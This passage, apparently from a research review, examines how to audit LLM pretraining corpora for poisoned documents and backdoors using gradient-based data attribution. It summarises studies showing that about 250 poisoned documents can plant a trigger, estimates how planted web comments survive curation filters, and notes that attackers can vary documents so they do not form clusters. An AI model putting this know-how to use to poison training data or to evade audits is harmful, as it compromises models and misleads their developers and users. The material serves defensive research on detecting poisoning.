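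Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire pretraining corpus. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Without first filtering the passages by their words or taking a sample, they scored every passage against 5,415 factual queries, such as which country a college is in. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

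TrackStar uses the same two-sided projection as LoGra to reduce each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Before the projection, it divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate. After the projection, it gives less weight to whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of the question, and scales every gradient to length one.

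The table compares TrackStar with BM25, the ordinary text encoder Gecko, and a version of TrackStar without the last two adjustments. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first passage that states the fact, so it would be 1 if that passage always came first. The last column gives the change in the probability of the answer after one more training step on a retrieved passage.

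| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without the last two adjustments | 1.5% | 0.003 | +0.04% |

BM25 was clearly better at finding text that states the fact. TrackStar found passages that changed the model more when it was trained on them, but this test favours TrackStar, because a training step follows the gradient and TrackStar picks passages by their gradients. BM25 also benefits from queries that name the people and places in question. An auditor who knew a backdoor's trigger could search for it in the same way.

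Some of TrackStar's mistakes would be a nuisance in an audit. For a question about the language of the word "Présent", it returned a page that repeats a notice about the languages an entry is available in. Chang and colleagues suspect that weakly relevant sentences add up when a passage repeats them many times.

In the same study, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank for finding the right sentences fell from 0.401 with about 300 distractors per query to 0.001 with 19.6 million sentences to search. A method that finds poison in a few thousand examples may therefore be useless on a whole corpus.

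Later studies, such as the tests of STRIDE, have mostly searched smaller collections. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues still ranked only a sample of their corpus because scoring all of it would have taken too much compute.

### Alternatives to stored gradients

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids both the Hessian and the stored gradients. It draws many sets of parameters from around the trained ones and measures the covariance between the loss on a training example and the query. In the example where the model is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the parameter θ would come from a bell curve centred on 4 with a variance of ¼. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 10 is then ¼ × (4 − 10) = −1.5, the same as the influence function gives.

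The method works on models with billions of parameters and matches the accuracy of the best classical influence functions. It suits questions about a limited set of texts, because it doesn't require hours of preparation before the first query. On a full corpus it would lose this advantage, since every draw of the parameters requires another forward pass over every document.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) instead tries to predict the gradient ranking from the text. It computes real gradients for a small set of examples, then trains a small encoder so that the similarity of two embeddings imitates the similarity of the two gradients. Each new document then needs only one pass through the encoder. With a 68-million-parameter encoder, this was 35 times as fast as running LoGra on the four-billion-parameter target model and 18 times as fast as running LoGra on a smaller substitute.

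In one test, Kachler and colleagues hid 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. Influcoder had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.646, compared with 0.659 for the gradient method LESS and 0.544 for the same kind of encoder without the special training. Influcoder took about two minutes, or six including the training, while LESS took 80 minutes. But Influcoder's accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text absent from its training data, which is a serious problem for an audit of the web, where the auditor is looking for poison nobody has seen before.

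### The number of documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which ordinary text was followed by a trigger and then random tokens. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. This finding makes a large corpus harder to audit than it would be if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of it.

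The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The researchers counted about 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the largest training set. Banerjee and Aarne use a figure of 287,000 tokens. The attack results agree with Manoj and Blum's proof for models that fit their data perfectly.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more harmful ones might need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also continued training a Pythia model on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

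### How much poison survives curation

Attackers can't usually add documents to a corpus directly. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied one indirect route, posting automated comments on other people's web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they took pages that a web crawler had already saved and replaced existing comments with their own, which averaged about 37 words. They then ran the pages through the open pipeline used to build the Dolma 3 corpus.

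Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. On those pages, text-extraction software kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time. Of the pages that kept it, 28.8% passed rules about features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Multiplying these shares gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. An attacker who could recognize pages with comments in advance would need to try only about 6,300, if all of them accepted the comment.

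The filters weren't designed to catch attackers, and pages with planted comments passed them almost as often as pages with the original comments (5.5% against 7.2%). Some developers also have a language model rewrite their web text. Rewriting removed gibberish attacks like the one Souly and colleagues studied, but about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's opinions survived.

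Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 documents to argue that the attack is practical, but those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments are enough. In the researchers' own training runs, the comments favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's choice 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. That much poisoned text amounts to roughly 10,000 comments, which would require attempts on about eight million pages. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference shrank from 11.2 to 2.3 percentage points.

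Short poisoned comments are also hard for an audit to find. Most gradient methods average the loss over the whole document, so if a 50-token comment sits in a 1,000-token page, the other 95% of the page can mask its effect. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to score individual tokens and combine the highest scores. This gave better results in tests that used invented facts, so that only the planted documents could be their source.

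### One poisoned document in a million

Suppose 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned, or about one in a million. A filter that catches every poisoned document and flags only 0.1% of the corpus would have an AUC of at least 0.999, better than that of almost any audit of language-model data described so far. It would still flag 260,000 documents, more than 1,000 for each poisoned one. Reading them at one minute each would take one person over two years of full-time work.

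For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only one clean document in a million. Real detectors raise many more false alarms. GradSentry discarded about 3% of the examples in fine-tuning sets without poison, and the same rate here would discard almost eight million documents.

A developer who only wants a safe model can delete the flagged documents without reading them. Deleting all 260,000 would remove 0.1% of the corpus, far less than ordinary curation discards. Low precision is therefore mainly a problem for investigators, while recall matters more for prevention. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. An attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents, but to beat one with 99.9% recall by planting comments, they would have to try about 190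 million pages instead of 190,000.

Timing also complicates prevention. Before pretraining, the model under audit doesn't exist, so the developer has to use the gradients or activations of another model. Reddy and colleagues could hardly distinguish insecure from secure code using a model that had not yet trained on that code. After pretraining, the right model is available, but acting on the audit may require retraining from scratch.

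### Why a sample misses poison

Most attribution studies search a sample of the corpus. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on a behaviour is usually spread over many texts, so a sample should contain some of the relevant ones.

Random sampling doesn't work for rare poison. A sample of a billion tokens, like the one for LoGra, would be one 260th of the corpus. On average it would contain one of the 250 poisoned documents, with a 38% chance of containing none. Even if it contained one, an untargeted audit would have no group of similar documents to detect. A sample of five million documents would contain about five poisoned ones. An auditor looking for this kind of attack has to score every document, at least with a first filter that takes little compute.

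### Clusters and known behaviours

An auditor could make 260,000 flagged documents manageable by grouping those with similar gradients or activations. Poisoned documents that teach the same behaviour may end up in the same group. With 1,000 groups, the auditor could read five documents from each, or 5,000 in total, and look more closely at any group that seems suspicious.

The first filter also makes the poison easier to separate statistically. A spectral audit then needs a gap of about 32 standard deviations between poisoned and clean documents, down from about 1,000, if the filter kept all 250 poisoned documents and the remaining clean ones vary no more than before. That is still a large gap, and the clean documents that a filter flags by mistake may be the ones that most resemble poison. Web text also contains many innocent clusters, such as copies of the same notice, and an attacker can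 vary the poisoned documents so that they don't form a cluster. Reddy and colleagues propose combining their low-compute gradients with existing poison detectors but haven't tested the combination.

Once the auditor has groups of documents, it makes sense to estimate the effect of removing each group as a whole instead of adding up its documents' scores. *GRASP* (2026) was designed to do this for pretraining data. It represents each document by a compact sketch and includes a term for how much the documents in a group overlap. It can score 100,000 groups in five seconds, and the rank correlation between its estimates and the results of retraining was more than twice that of earlier methods.

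Knowing the behaviour helps more directly, because the auditor can rank the corpus by influence on it and start reading at the top. The TrackStar experiment suggests how well this might work for 250 poisoned documents. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 of the 365 million passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact. So a gradient search can find text about as rare as the poison. But those queries included the prompt that brings out the answer, and for a backdoor that prompt would contain the trigger. An auditor who has only seen the bad behaviour, or only suspects it, would have a weaker query, and no one has tested such a query on a poisoned corpus of this size.
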